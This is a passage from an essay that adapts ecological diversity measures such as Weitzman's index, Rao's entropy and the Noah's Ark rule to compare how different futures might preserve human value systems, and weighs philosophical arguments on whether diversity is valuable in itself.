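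*A Tale of Two Diversities* (Mulier, Courtois and Figuières, 2015) describes an extreme case in which items differ in only one variable and Rao's entropy amounts to the variance. If creeds differed only in their preferred tax rate, the score would be highest with half the people at the lowest rate, half at the highest and nobody in between. With ultrametric distances, by contrast, every item has a positive share when the score is highest. If two sister churches are 10 units apart and a philosophical school is 30 units from both, the score is highest with about 27% of people in each church and 45% in the school.

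### An effective number of value systems

Solow and Polasky (1994), in *Measuring biological diversity*, started by supposing that people want diversity because one of the species they protect might provide a cure for a disease, and that a second cure would add nothing. They assumed that each species has the same unknown chance of providing the cure and that the chances of similar species are correlated. A more varied set is then more likely to include at least one species that provides it. For value systems, the equivalent of a cure could be an outlook that a later society turns out to need.

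The method first converts each distance into a similarity, usually e^(−θd), which is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number θ sets how fast similarity fades. Each item then gets a weight w, chosen so that for every item i

Σ wⱼ e^(−θd(i, j)) = 1, summed over every j.

The score is the sum of the weights. Solow and Polasky call it the effective number of species, because ten unrelated items score 10 and ten near-copies score about 1.

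In Future A, both systems have the same weight w, and w + w e^(−6θ) = 1, so the score is 2/(1 + e^(−6θ)). The same reasoning gives a score of 4/(1 + e^(−θ))² for Future B.

| θ | Future A | Future B | Similarity of V1 and V2 | Similarity of V1 and V5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.87 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 42% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 37% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 3.95 | 0.7% | 0% |

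Future A ranks higher when θ is below about 0.87, and Future B ranks higher above it. Solow and Polasky found a similar reversal in real plant data. At θ = 0.1, three very different species scored 2.32 and nine similar ones scored 1.50, but at θ = 0.5 the nine scored higher, 3.66 to 3.00. A large θ makes the score close to a plain count.

It is hard to find a θ that fits our intuitions about the five rankings. At θ = 0.1, exact opposites count as more than half alike. At θ = 1, two rankings that agree on five of six pairs are only 37% alike.

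Solow and Polasky consider their measure similar to Weitzman's at θ = 0.1, because both rank the three different plants first. The two measures also rank Futures A and B in the same order. However, adding the intermediate positions V2, V3 and V4 to Future A raises Weitzman's score from 6 to 10, and the Solow–Polasky score only from 1.29 to 1.30.

The score also gives only a lower limit on the chance of finding the cure. If each item has chance p of being the cure and the set scores V, the chance that at least one works is at least pV/(1 − p + pV). For Future A at θ = 0.1 and p = 10%, this limit is 12.5% and the actual chance is 14.1%. A set with a higher score therefore has a higher lower limit, but doesn't necessarily have a higher chance of containing the cure.

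Solow and Polasky conjectured that, with exponential similarities, the score always lies between 1 and the number of items and never falls when distances grow. An example with five items refutes both parts. Suppose three creeds are 2 units from one another, two more creeds are 2 units apart, and every creed in the first group is 1 unit from every creed in the second. At θ = 0.35, the five creeds score 5.8, more than the conjectured maximum of 5. Raising θ to 0.4 has the same effect as making every distance a seventh longer, and the score falls to 1.8.

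Kendall distances can't form this pattern. For rankings, the score is always positive and never falls when someone adds a ranking.

### Combining shares and similarities

Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity: the importance of species similarity*, use both kinds of information. They first work out how ordinary each value system is, meaning the average similarity between one of its holders and a random member of the population. If zᵢⱼ is the similarity of systems i and j, the ordinariness of i is

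oᵢ = Σ zᵢⱼ pⱼ, summed over every j.

Diversity is high when the typical person is not very ordinary. The score is

D = (Σ pᵢ oᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), summed over every system that somebody holds,

with limiting values at q = 1 and q = ∞, where the formula itself doesn't work. The parameter q sets how little rare systems count. At q = 0 they have the most influence, and at q = ∞ only the most ordinary system matters. Like the Solow–Polasky score, D is an effective number, so a population with S equally common and totally dissimilar systems scores S.

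The table uses θ = 0.1.

| Population | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A, 50:50 | 1.291 | 1.291 | 1.291 | 1.291 |
| Future A, 90:10 | 1.111 | 1.098 | 1.088 | 1.047 |
| Future A, 99:1 | 1.013 | 1.010 | 1.009 | 1.005 |
| Future B, equal shares | 1.102 | 1.102 | 1.102 | 1.102 |

With a 90:10 split, Future A is more diverse than Future B at q = 0 and less diverse at q = 1. Reversals like this are common in ecology. Leinster and Cobbold compared 16 sites on the Norwegian seabed, treating all species as totally dissimilar. In at least 53 of the 120 pairs, which site was more diverse depended on q. They recommend plotting the score against q instead of picking one value, and varying θ as well.

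Weitzman's score counts an enclave in full, but setting q = 0 does so only if the enclave's values have nothing in common with anyone else's. At θ = 1, V5 adds about 0.80 to Future A's score when 1% of people hold it, but only 0.0004 when one person in a million does. The contribution shrinks because V5's similarity to V1, though tiny, is much larger than a share of one in a million.

At q = 2, the score is 1 divided by the average similarity of two random people. Leinster and Cobbold also allow similarity to fall linearly with distance, reaching zero at some maximum. With a maximum of 6, the score at q = 2 is 1/(1 − Q/6), where Q is Rao's entropy, so it always gives the same ranking as Rao's entropy. The exponential version can rank populations differently. In the 90:10 case, Future A has the higher Rao's entropy, 1.08 to 1, but Future B has the higher score in the table at q = 2.

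The straight line fits the rankings better in one way, because it makes V1 and V2 83% alike and V1 and V5 not alike at all. But the ceiling on Rao's entropy then limits the score too. At q = 2, an evenly split Future A scores 2, the highest score possible for any population that ranks four goods.

The connection with Solow and Polasky's measure appears when the shares are chosen to give the highest score. Leinster and Meckes proved in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) that one set of shares gives the highest score for every q, and that this score is the same for every q. According to Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), it always equals the Solow–Polasky score of some subset of the items. For both Future A and Future B, that subset contains all the items, and equal shares give the highest score.

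The population shares that maximize diversity can leave out a value system entirely, as Leinster and Meckes point out for species. For all five systems at θ = 0.1, the best shares are about 46% for V5, 29% for V1, 13% each for V2 and V3, and zero for V4. A government that adjusted its population to maximize this score would let V4 die out, even though removing V4 from the full set lowers Weitzman's score from 10 to 8. I would not use the best shares as a target for preservation.

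### What the axioms rule out

The four measures differ on some simple requirements.

| Requirement | Weitzman | Rao | Solow–Polasky | Leinster–Cobbold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new value system never lowers the score | yes | no | yes for rankings, not always otherwise | no |
| Listing one system as two identical ones changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Any longer distance raises the score | not always | yes | not always | yes |
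| The unit of distance can't change the order of two sets | yes | yes | no | no |

Mironov and Prokhorenkova tested fourteen measures against three axioms. One is the rule about duplicates discussed earlier. The other two require that longer distances raise the score and that small changes in distance change it only slightly. None of the fourteen measures satisfied all three. The two researchers did not test Weitzman's score. It fails only the axiom about longer distances, because increasing a middle distance can leave the score unchanged.

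Rao's entropy and the Leinster–Cobbold family both break the rule about duplicates. For equal shares, Rao's entropy is proportional to the average distance. Suppose two people hold V1 and two hold V5. If one of the V1 holders adopts V2, the number of value systems rises from two to three, but Rao's entropy falls from 3 to 2.875. This is a serious fault in a measure of which value systems survive, but less clearly a fault in a measure of disagreement, because the person who switched is now one step closer to the V5 holders.

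Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard to compute. Ban, Roh and colleagues found one that is easier to compute for points in Euclidean space, such as profiles of weights (*Geometric Kernel Diversity*, 2026). Each point becomes a hill with a volume of one, and the score is the total volume the hills cover, counting overlaps once. The problem remains open for other kinds of distance.

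Even this measure needs a scale, σ, for the width of the hills. For the profiles of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% used earlier, Future B scores 2.54 and Future A scores 1.91 when σ is 10 percentage points. When σ is 50, Future A scores 1.41 and Future B scores 1.30. The measure satisfies all three axioms, but which future it ranks as more diverse still depends on σ.

One of Dowden's axioms would exclude every measure with such a scale, because it requires the ranking of two sets to stay the same when we multiply all the distances by a constant. Similarly, which of two galaxies is more spread out should not depend on whether we measure in kilometres or light-years. This is a good objection to fixing θ = 1 without giving a reason. But θ can also express a real judgment about how different two outlooks must be before they count as separate. Weitzman's score avoids θ by assuming that distances add up,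 but the square-root example showed that this assumption can also determine the result.

Pereverdieva, Ezendam and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Indicators for Multiobjective Diversity Optimization*, compared measures for generating varied designs, such as alternative plans for a building. They left out Weitzman's score as computationally intractable, but computation is hardly a problem for a list of a dozen traditions.

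### Weitzman against Rao as a goal for conservation

Mulier and colleagues asked whether a park manager who can afford to protect only one of three species would choose differently under Weitzman's index and Rao's. When the species differed only in their chances of survival, the manager would tend to protect the safer species under Weitzman's index and the more fragile one under Rao's. When the species differed in their distances or in how they affected one another's survival, the two indices mostly led to the same choice.

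For example, suppose the two sister churches have survival chances of 90% and 50%, the philosophical school has 80%, and a grant can raise one church's chance by ten percentage points. If only one of the three survives, the score is the starting value of 30.

| Church that gets the grant | Gain in expected Weitzman score | Gain on Rao's index |
|---|---|---|
| The safer one (90%) | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| The more fragile one (50%) | 1.2 | 6.6 |

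Weitzman's score gives 20 points to the heritage the churches share, which survives if either church does. Protecting one church therefore helps preserve that heritage only if the other dies out. Since the fragile church is more likely to die out, the grant does more good if it goes to the safer one. Rao's index, however, counts only pairs of surviving churches. Saving the fragile church adds more to this index because the safer church will probably survive to form a pair with it.

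Weitzman's advice here is uncomfortable because it sends money to the tradition that needs it least. It also depends on the grant raising either church's chance of survival by the same ten points. Money might often do more for a struggling tradition than for a secure one, and then funding the fragile church could score higher on both indices. In this example, it would if the grant raised that church's chance by 17 points instead of ten.

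In this study, Mulier and colleagues calculate "Rao's index" with survival probabilities in place of the population shares in the definition above. These probabilities need not add up to 100%, so the index is an expected total of the distances between survivors rather than an average over people. The study therefore provides little evidence about how Rao's entropy would rank futures by the disagreement among their inhabitants.

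### Which formula answers which question

Newman and Peres-Neto argue that people will always contest what diversity means, so no single measure can be definitive. Choosing a measure is easier with a particular question in mind.

| Question | Formula | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the surviving value systems differ, however few people hold them? | Weitzman | distances that can sensibly be added |
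| Does every answer still have a defender? | attribute count | a list of attributes and their weights |
| How much would two random people disagree? | Rao | distances and population shares |
| How many clearly separate outlooks survive? | Solow–Polasky | distances and θ |
| How many clearly separate outlooks are common enough to matter? | Leinster–Cobbold | distances, shares, θ and q |

Weitzman's score is the natural first choice for measuring the preservation of value systems over centuries, and the Solow–Polasky score, calculated over a range of θ, can serve as a check. Both need only a list of the surviving systems and the distances between them. Rao's entropy and the Leinster–Cobbold family also need population shares, and a forecast of those shares for the year 2500 would be even less reliable than a forecast of which systems survive.

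## Comparing two futures when survival is uncertain

A future can contain many value systems because old ones survived or because new ones appeared, and Weitzman's score does not separate the two. Scoring only the value systems from today that people still hold measures how much diversity the future preserves. Scoring old and new systems together gives the future's total diversity, and the difference between the two scores is the diversity added by new systems.

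Today's five value systems have a diversity score of 10 under the Kendall distance. Future A keeps only two of the systems but 60% of the score, while Future B keeps four systems but only 40% of the score. Adding a starting value of 6 to each score would change these percentages to 75% and 63%.

Suppose people in Future B later develop the ranking TKWL, which is one swap from the lost V5. The overall score rises from 4 to 10, the same as today's, but the preserved score stays at 4 because it counts only exact matches. This may seem too strict, since the new ranking is so close to V5. Exact matching would also treat a tradition as extinct if it had reversed two neighbouring priorities over five centuries. An alternative is to calculate how much the overall score would rise if all of today's systems came back. Here it would rise from 10 to 11, so one point of today's diversity is missing. Without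 the new ranking, six points would be missing. Exact matching suits someone who wants particular traditions to continue, while the alternative suits someone who wants the same range of outlooks to remain.

Two futures can be compared without probabilities when one keeps every value system that the other keeps and more. Its Weitzman score is then never lower. So making one system safer, without affecting the others, never lowers the average score across possible futures.

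### Averaging over possible survivors

Expected diversity is the average of the score over all possible sets of survivors, weighted by their probabilities:

E[V] = Σ P(Q) V(Q), summed over every possible set of survivors Q.

Suppose each system in either future survives to some later date with probability q, independently of the others. Future A, which contains V1 and V5, scores 6 if both survive and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 6q². Future B, which contains four systems, scores 4 if all four survive, 3 if any three survive, and 1 or 2 if only two survive, depending on which two. Its expected score is q²(8 − 4q).

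| Chance that each system survives | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.86 | 3.56 |
| 70% | 2.94 | 2.55 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Future A's lead shrinks as survival becomes less likely, because its whole score depends on both systems surviving. The futures tie at 50%, and Future B is ahead below that.

These figures leave out the starting value, which no longer cancels when there is a chance that nothing survives. Including it favours the future that is more likely to keep at least one system. For rankings of four goods, a reasonable starting value is 6, the number of pairwise judgments in each ranking. With that value, Future A scores higher only if each system's chance of surviving is above about 72%.

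Nehring and Puppe describe a comparison that needs no weights or distances. If every attribute is at least as likely to survive under one policy as under another, the first policy's expected attribute count is at least as high, whatever the weights. This doesn't settle the choice between A and B at a survival chance of 70%. The judgment that tradition matters more than liberty has a 70% chance of surviving in Future A and none in Future B. The judgment that liberty matters more than welfare has a 70% chance in Future A and a 91% chance in Future B, where two systems contain it.

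When nobody can estimate the survival probabilities, one fallback is to treat them all alike. *I-HEDGE*, a paper on choosing species for conservation, describes a measure that does this. It scores each species by its average contribution when every size of surviving set is equally likely, as is every set of a given size. For the five systems, it gives 4.4 of the 10 points to V5, 1.7 to V1, 1.4 to V4, and 1.2 each to V2 and V3. These figures show that V5's importance does not depend on the other four all surviving, though they are not a forecast.

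### Which crane to help

Weitzman calculated expected diversity for the fifteen crane species. Crane experts estimated each species' chance of extinction within 50 years, and the lowest estimate was 1%, for the sandhill crane. The experts agreed more about how the species ranked by risk than about the exact numbers. Weitzman assumed that the species' fates were independent and that each species' risk stayed the same in every later 50-year period.

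A computer then calculated the probability and the diversity score of every possible set of survivors in each period. It added up the probability-weighted average scores for all periods, discounted at 2.5% a year, so a point of diversity 50 years ahead counted for about 29% of a point today.

Weitzman next asked how much this total would change if each species became slightly safer. The table shows the results for six of the fifteen crane species. Each of the last two columns adds up to 100 across all fifteen.

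| Crane | Chance of extinction in 50 years | Benefit of cutting the chance by one percentage point | Benefit of cutting the chance by the same fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey crowned | 6% | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Sandhill | 1% | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Siberian | 35% | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| Black crowned | 19% | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Whooping | 35% | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Red-crowned | 29% | 2.9 | 5.7 |

The sandhill crane, the safest of all, ranks second in the third column. It has no close relatives, so nothing similar would remain if it disappeared. The whooping crane ranks low because it belongs to a group of five close relatives, and one of these, the Eurasian crane, is almost certain to survive.

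The two crowned cranes are the most surprising case, because a percentage point of survival probability is worth more when it goes to the grey crowned crane, even though the black crowned crane is three times as likely to disappear. The two are close relatives and are nearly equally far from every other crane. Suppose we could take one point of survival probability from the black crowned crane and give it to the grey. The chance that both survive would fall from 76.14% to 76%, and the chance that both disappear would fall from 1.14% to 1%. Both chances fall by 0.14 points, but the second drop matters more because losing both species would leave no relative closer than 336 units, whereas losing only one would leave the other 86 units away.

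The effect gets stronger over a longer horizon, since the endangered species is less likely to survive that long anyway. The same effect favoured the safer of the two sister churches earlier.

The paradox assumes that raising the chance of survival by one point costs the same for every species. Weitzman thought it would generally be cheaper to reduce a high risk by one point than a low one, so he did not conclude that conservationists should neglect endangered birds. If the cost per point is inversely proportional to the risk, the last column is the right guide. The paradox then disappears, the Siberian crane comes first by a wide margin, and the sandhill crane falls to fourteenth. The last column also seems the better default for value systems, since money may do more for a struggling tradition than for a secure one.

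The crane estimates also show why population size is a poor substitute for survival probability. The Siberian crane had about 2,500 wild birds, far more than the equally endangered whooping crane, but its numbers were falling and it had to migrate over 5,000 miles through threatened habitat. Similarly, a creed with 2,500 ageing members and no converts may be in more danger than one with 150 members whose children remain in it. But crane specialists could draw on decades of counts and known habitats, and there is no comparable evidence about which moral outlooks die out.

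### The Noah's Ark rule

A funder also needs to know what protection costs. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah choosing species for an ark with limited room, where a place on board stands for any project that improves a species' chances. The resulting rule gives each species a priority

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C.

D is distinctiveness, the amount by which expected diversity rises per unit of survival probability. U is direct utility, any value the species has apart from diversity. ΔP is how much the project raises the species' chance of survival, and C is the project's cost. Noah boards species in order of R until the ark is full.

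The sister churches and the philosophical school can illustrate the rule, with the same distances, starting value and chances of survival as before. Each church's distinctiveness is 30 minus the product of the 20 points of shared heritage and its sister's chance of survival. That gives 20 for the safer church, whose sister has a 50% chance, and 12 for the more fragile one, whose sister has a 90% chance. The school shares nothing with either church, so its distinctiveness is 30. The projects and their costs are invented.

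| Tradition | D | Gain in survival | Cost (millions) | R, with U = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer church | 20 | 5 points | 1 | 1.0 |
| More fragile church | 12 | 30 points | 3 | 1.2 |
| School | 30 | 10 points | 2 | 1.5 |

With five million to spend, a foundation would fund the school and the fragile church. If it also gave the safer church a direct utility of 5, perhaps for its music, that church's priority would rise to 1.25, above the fragile church's.

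The formula counts what people like separately, as U. US spending on endangered species suggests how much that matters. In *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, Moore, Stokes and colleagues found that this spending was heavily biased towards vertebrates, with two fish, Chinook salmon and steelhead, receiving about a third of all the money between 1993 and 2016. The official priority numbers for endangered species also differ sharply from Weitzman's rule, because they rank species first by degree of threat, then by potential for recovery, with distinctiveness only breaking ties. A fund for dying traditions that always helped the most endangered first would also put threat before distinctiveness, and could spend everything on traditions nearly identical to secure ones.

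The rule is an approximation, because each project changes the distinctiveness of other items. Once the fragile church's chance of survival rises to 80%, the safer church's distinctiveness falls from 20 to 14. Finding the exact best plan is much harder. *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of the Generalized Noah's Ark Problem* (Komusiewicz and Schestag, 2023) studies a version with several possible projects for each species, and *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard even when species differ only in cost. A computer could still check every plan for a dozen traditions. Errors in estimating ΔP would probably be far larger than the error from the approximation.

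### Why the best plan is lopsided

Weitzman also proved that the best plan gives full protection to some species, partial protection to at most one, and minimal protection to the rest.

The reason is that the two churches share some of their heritage. Suppose each has a 50% chance of survival, and a foundation can add 40 percentage points in total. If one church gets all 40, the chances become 90% and 50%, and the expected score of the two churches is 33.0. If the foundation divides the points equally, both chances become 70% and the expected score is 32.2. The expected number of surviving churches is 1.4 either way, but the even split makes it more likely that both survive and the shared heritage is preserved twice. Marginal Revolution describes an extreme example from Weitzman, in which two species have survival chances of 99% and 1%, and an extra percentage point should go to the first.

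This argument can fail when the items have little in common. V1 and V5 disagree about everything. Without a starting value, a single survivor scores zero, so their expected score is 6 times the product of their chances of survival. Splitting the 40 points evenly gives 6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.94, while concentrating them gives 6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.70. The two plans tie at a starting value of 6, and concentrating the points scores higher only above that. The advice to back favourites therefore depends on how much a funder values having any survivor compared with having two different ones.

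Weitzman's proof assumes that each extra point of survival for a species costs the same, which he defended as an acceptable approximation over a narrow range. Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, cite evidence that protecting threatened Australian birds gets more expensive as their risk of extinction approaches zero. The same is probably true of traditions, since the first school for a dying tradition's children might save it but the tenth would do little. If so, a foundation should often stop before any tradition is completely safe and spend the rest of its money elsewhere.

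### When value systems affect one another's survival

All these calculations assume that protecting one item doesn't change the others' chances of survival. *Extending Weitzman's economic ranking of biodiversity protection* (2005) argues that the original rule can give incorrect advice because it makes this assumption. Value systems interact at least as much as species do. Their followers compete for converts, provoke one another, and sometimes protect one another.

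Courtois and colleagues add these effects to the rule. For two species, the chance that the first survives is

P₁ = q₁ + x₁ + r₁₂P₂,

where q₁ is its basic chance, x₁ is the gain from protecting it directly, and r₁₂ is how much its chance changes for each point that the second species gains. A similar equation holds for the second. If both cost the same to protect, the priority of the first is proportional to its own value, D + U, plus r₂₁ times the value of the second.

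Suppose a missionary creed has a value of 24 and a local tradition has a value of 20. Under the original rule, the creed comes first. But suppose each point of survival that the creed gains takes half a point from the tradition, while each point the tradition gains takes only a tenth of a point from the creed. Helping the creed is then worth 24 − 10 = 14, and helping the tradition is worth 20 − 2.4 = 17.6, so the order reverses. The creed would need to be at least 36% more valuable than the tradition to stay first. If its value were below 10, helping it would lower expected diversity.

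Courtois and colleagues describe two other kinds of interaction that can reverse priorities. A predator depends on its prey, so protecting the prey may be the best way to keep both. The Shakers, who were celibate, similarly depended on converts raised in other churches. In a mutually beneficial relationship, such as that between a plant and its pollinator, priority can go to whichever helps the other more.

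The same reasoning can justify protecting a system that adds little diversity itself. Suppose a tolerant creed has a value of only 2, but each point added to its survival probability adds 0.3 points to that of each of five minority traditions worth 10 apiece. Protecting the creed is then worth 2 + (5 × 0.3 × 10) = 17, more than protecting an isolated tradition worth 12. Nehring and Puppe make the same point about keystone species, on which whole ecosystems depend. That role belongs in the survival probabilities, and adding it to the species' direct value as well would count it twice. *The ecological importance of species and the Noah's Ark problem* likewise recommends loading the ark with a working ecosystem instead of charismatic and distinct species.

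Which future scores higher can also depend on whether one system's survival affects the other's. If each system has a 70% chance of surviving, independently of the others, Future A has an expected score of 2.94 and Future B has 2.55. But V1 and V5 are exact opposites, and their holders may try to suppress each other. The probability that both survive could then be as low as 40%, which would reduce Future A's score to 2.4. If the main danger were instead a catastrophe that would destroy both, that probability could be as high as 70%, which would raise the score to 4.2.

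Ecologists can at least observe which species eat which, but a forecaster of value systems would have to guess at the interaction terms from a few historical cases, such as what happened to local religions after missionaries arrived. Where the history doesn't show whether a term is positive or negative, a sensible report would try both.

### Certain lock-in against two fragile systems

Lock-in is a lasting state in which one value system prevails and nothing can displace it. Suppose one possible future locks in a single system with certainty. In the other, which is open, V1 and V5 each have an independent 30% chance of surviving. The lock-in future always scores d0, the starting value. In the open future, both systems, only one, or neither may survive.

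| Survivors | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| both | 9% | d0 + 6 |
| exactly one | 42% | d0 |
| neither | 49% | 0 |

The open future has an expected score of 0.51·d0 + 0.54, where d0 is the starting value. Lock-in scores d0, so it scores higher when d0 is more than 0.54/0.49, or about 1.10. For example, if d0 is 0, the open future scores 0.54 and lock-in scores 0. If d0 is 6, lock-in scores 6 and the open future scores 3.6.

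A starting value as small as 1.10 is hard to defend here, because having one value system instead of none would then increase diversity only slightly more than adding V2 to V1. Weitzman's starting value for the cranes was larger than the distance between any two species. If we follow him and set d0 to at least the largest distance, 6, lock-in wins whenever each of the two systems has less than a 50% chance of surviving. If each has a 70% chance, lock-in wins only if d0 exceeds about 33.

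The calculation also depends on what happens when neither system survives. A score of zero is correct if everyone is dead. It is also correct as a measure of preservation if people have merely adopted other values. But in that second case the overall score would be at least d0, because somebody still holds some value system. The open future would then have an expected overall score of at least d0 + 0.54 and would beat lock-in whatever the starting value. Anyone who cites this calculation in favour of lock-in should therefore say how much of the 49% is extinction and how much is ordinary moral change. (Whether a high score makes either future better is a further question.)

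### How far ahead to look

The date of the comparison can change the result even if the estimated risks stay the same. Suppose each system in Futures A and B has a 90% chance of surviving any given 50-year period, and the starting value is 6.

| Expected score | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 years | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| After 200 years | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| After 500 years | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Sum over all 50-year periods, discounted at 2.5% a year | 4.3 | 3.8 |
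| Sum over all 50-year periods, undiscounted | 108 | 139 |

Future A leads for about 160 years, while both of its systems will probably last. After that, Future B is more likely to have at least one surviving system because it has more of them. A discount rate of 2.5% gives most of the weight to the early period, so Future A has the higher total, but without discounting, Future B does.

For the cranes, Weitzman found that varying the discount rate between 1% and 5% made no substantial difference to the general picture. This gives little reassurance about comparisons over many centuries. At 2.5%, a point of diversity 500 years from now counts for about four millionths of a point today, so what happens to value systems after 2500 could hardly affect the total.

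Nehring and Puppe describe a choice between saving two species that depends on the discount rate. One is a rhinoceros, whose few relatives are all endangered, and the other is a unique local species with a fair number of distant relatives. Saving the local species brings a larger benefit at first, but the benefit of saving the rhinoceros grows as its relatives die out and it becomes the only remaining animal with their shared features. With a low enough discount rate, the rhinoceros is the better choice. Likewise, one branch of a declining religious family could be the better choice to save, even if that branch looks redundant today because three sister branches still have members.

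Expected diversity already includes the uncertainty of distant forecasts in its survival probabilities, so discounting future diversity for that reason would count the uncertainty twice. For a question about long-run preservation, it seems better to report undiscounted scores at several fixed dates. A reader who prefers diversity sooner can then apply a discount rate to these scores.

### Values that do not exist yet

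Over long periods, new value systems may matter more than surviving ones. Kassar and Lasserre (2002), in *Species Preservation and Biodiversity Value*, ignore new species because these arise on a longer time scale. That is reasonable for birds but much less so for value systems. The Bahá'í faith, for example, was founded in the nineteenth century and already has millions of followers.

Nobody can measure the distance to a system that nobody has thought of, but the surviving systems may limit what is likely to develop. Suppose each survivor gives rise to every ranking one swap away from it. Future A would grow from two systems to eight, and Future B from four to eight. Without a starting value, Future A would score 16 and Future B 14. Future A would still lead by two points, but its lead would fall from 50% of Future B's score to 14%.

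The new rankings in Future A include V2 and V3, which had both disappeared. Future B does not get V5 back, because even V4 is four swaps away from it. If reinvented systems count as preserved, Future A's preserved score rises from 6 to 8, while Future B's stays at 4. A historian might refuse to count them, since the people who now hold V2 never learned it from anyone who held it before. Still, the example gives a reason to worry more about losing unusual systems than about losing near-copies, which later generations could rediscover more easily. This reason is weaker if moral change often happens in leaps, as when someone brought up in one tradition founds its opposite.

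Kassar and Lasserre offer a related reason based on future usefulness. In their model, several species can provide the same service, people use only the best one at a time, and extinction is irreversible. A species with no present use can still be worth keeping because it may later become the best. Keeping it is worth more when its future usefulness is more uncertain, and less when the species' usefulness tends to rise and fall together. If similar outlooks tend to succeed and fail in the same circumstances, V2 would be poor insurance for a society that relied on V1. V5 would be more likely to help when V1 failed, although a society that had always put liberty first might find it very hard to adopt.

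## What a higher score shows about which future is better

A future with more diversity is better only if diversity is worth having and no other difference between the futures outweighs it. Weitzman's formula can't show whether either condition holds, because it measures only how much the items in a collection differ, whether those items are valuable or harmful.

### Livermore's case for varied worlds

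Livermore argues that, other things being equal, a world is better if the subjective experiences in it are more varied. This view, called heteric welfarism (from the Greek word for "different"), treats variety as a factor in how good a world is, alongside two that many moral theories already include: how much well-being the world contains and how fairly people share it.

The main support comes from Copied Colonies, the thought experiment behind the near-identical space colonies mentioned earlier. An advanced society plans to settle other solar systems by sending ships of frozen embryos, with robots to raise the first generation. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits one set of embryos into identical twins, so every colony starts with the same million people. Under the Unique Plan, every colony starts with different people. Identical colonies are easier to produce, so the Identical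 Plan reaches more stars and creates more good lives.

Two practical reasons favour the Unique Plan. Varied colonies are less likely to all fail in the same way, and colonists might think less of their own projects if they knew that near-copies elsewhere were pursuing the same ones. Livermore removes both reasons by assuming that the extra colonies more than make up for the shared risk and that the colonists don't mind having copies. Anyone who still thinks the Identical Plan is worse in some respect seems to care about variety itself. Similarly, many people who object to inequality would still object even if nobody in the unequal society minded it.

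Livermore would compare such worlds with Weitzman's index. Even if nobody can calculate the index, it can guide rough judgments, because a new experience raises it most when that experience is very unlike the ones a world already contains.

A reader can accept the assumptions in Copied Colonies, agree to ignore the risk of a shared disaster, and still be influenced by that risk. Forethought, which defends a similar view, concludes that neither the usefulness of variety nor doubt about which lives are best fully explains the intuition. But in a reply to critics, Forethought accepts that some people think endless copies of the best life would be the best future. An argument that starts from the opposite intuition gives them little reason to change their minds.

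### How much diversity might be worth

Baum and Owe also ask whether diversity is good in itself, but they don't limit the question to experience. They imagine choosing objects for a capsule that will outlast the universe. People might want it to hold a cup, a ball and a shoe only because these would be relics of humanity, so they replace these with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit. These objects can exist only inside the capsule, and we know only that they differ. Baum and Owe would still take one of each, and would still hope for that result if a random process made the choice. For Livermore, nothing in a world without experience matters morally, so the capsule's contents would make no difference.

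The second thought experiment is a box that maximizes the diversity of whatever people put in it, at no cost and with no side effects. Baum and Owe are drawn both to more diversity and to a happy medium. They tentatively prefer more, because they suspect that the appeal of a happy medium is mainly aesthetic or a sign that human minds can't cope with so much complexity. But if they had to fill a place with 100 objects, they would choose 80 to 90 types instead of 100, so that the number of objects of each type would vary too. Weitzman's score doesn't depend on those numbers, so giving up types to vary them would never raise it.

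In the third, a genie rearranges the entire universe in whatever way is morally best. If well-being is what matters, the result might be one blissful pattern repeated everywhere. One author would accept that and use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a little well-being for variety. Baum and Owe therefore agree that diversity has intrinsic value, though probably a weak one compared with other values. They make clear that these are their intuitions, and they disagree about whether to give up well-being for diversity, the trade-off that matters most for choosing between futures.

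Mosquera (2015), in *The harm they inflict when values conflict*, rejects even the weak version, arguing that diversity is a relation between things, not an intrinsic good, and often matters only as a means to something else, such as a stable ecosystem. Baum and Owe treat a frog and a human together as a single "group object" that has diversity as a property, just as a person has height. This answers the point about relations, but it doesn't show that having this property makes the group better.

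### From experiences to value systems

Livermore counts the disappearance of religions and worldviews as a loss of ways of experiencing the world, so value systems matter in this theory only through the lives of the people who hold them. A high score for value systems is weak evidence of varied experience, because two farmers in neighbouring valleys might hold V1 and V5 and still spend almost identical days. A pilot and a shepherd might also both hold V1 and have little else in common.

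Values also affect how people treat one another, which makes it much harder to keep other things equal. Future A gets its higher score from two peoples who disagree about every pair of goods. They may well fight, so Future B could easily be happier. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, reports that the philosopher Joseph Raz found the potential for conflict between cultures in one society clearer than any benefit to individual autonomy.

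Another difference is that value systems contradict one another. People who hold V1 think V5 is mistaken, whereas nobody thinks that about an octopus's experience. Baum and Owe call it a quandary that, if moral diversity is good in itself, then it is good that people disagree about what is good in itself. They find this conclusion plausible and would choose people with varied moral views for the capsule. But someone who is confident in their own morality may see the disagreement only as other people pursuing the wrong ends.

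One argument for variety of experience also works badly for values. Forethought points out that most people, offered an immensely long life, would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one. If variety is good within a life, it may be good across lives too. But few people would choose to devote one century to V1 and the next to its exact opposite. Anyone who did would probably hope to learn from it, in which case the variety would be useful rather than good in itself.

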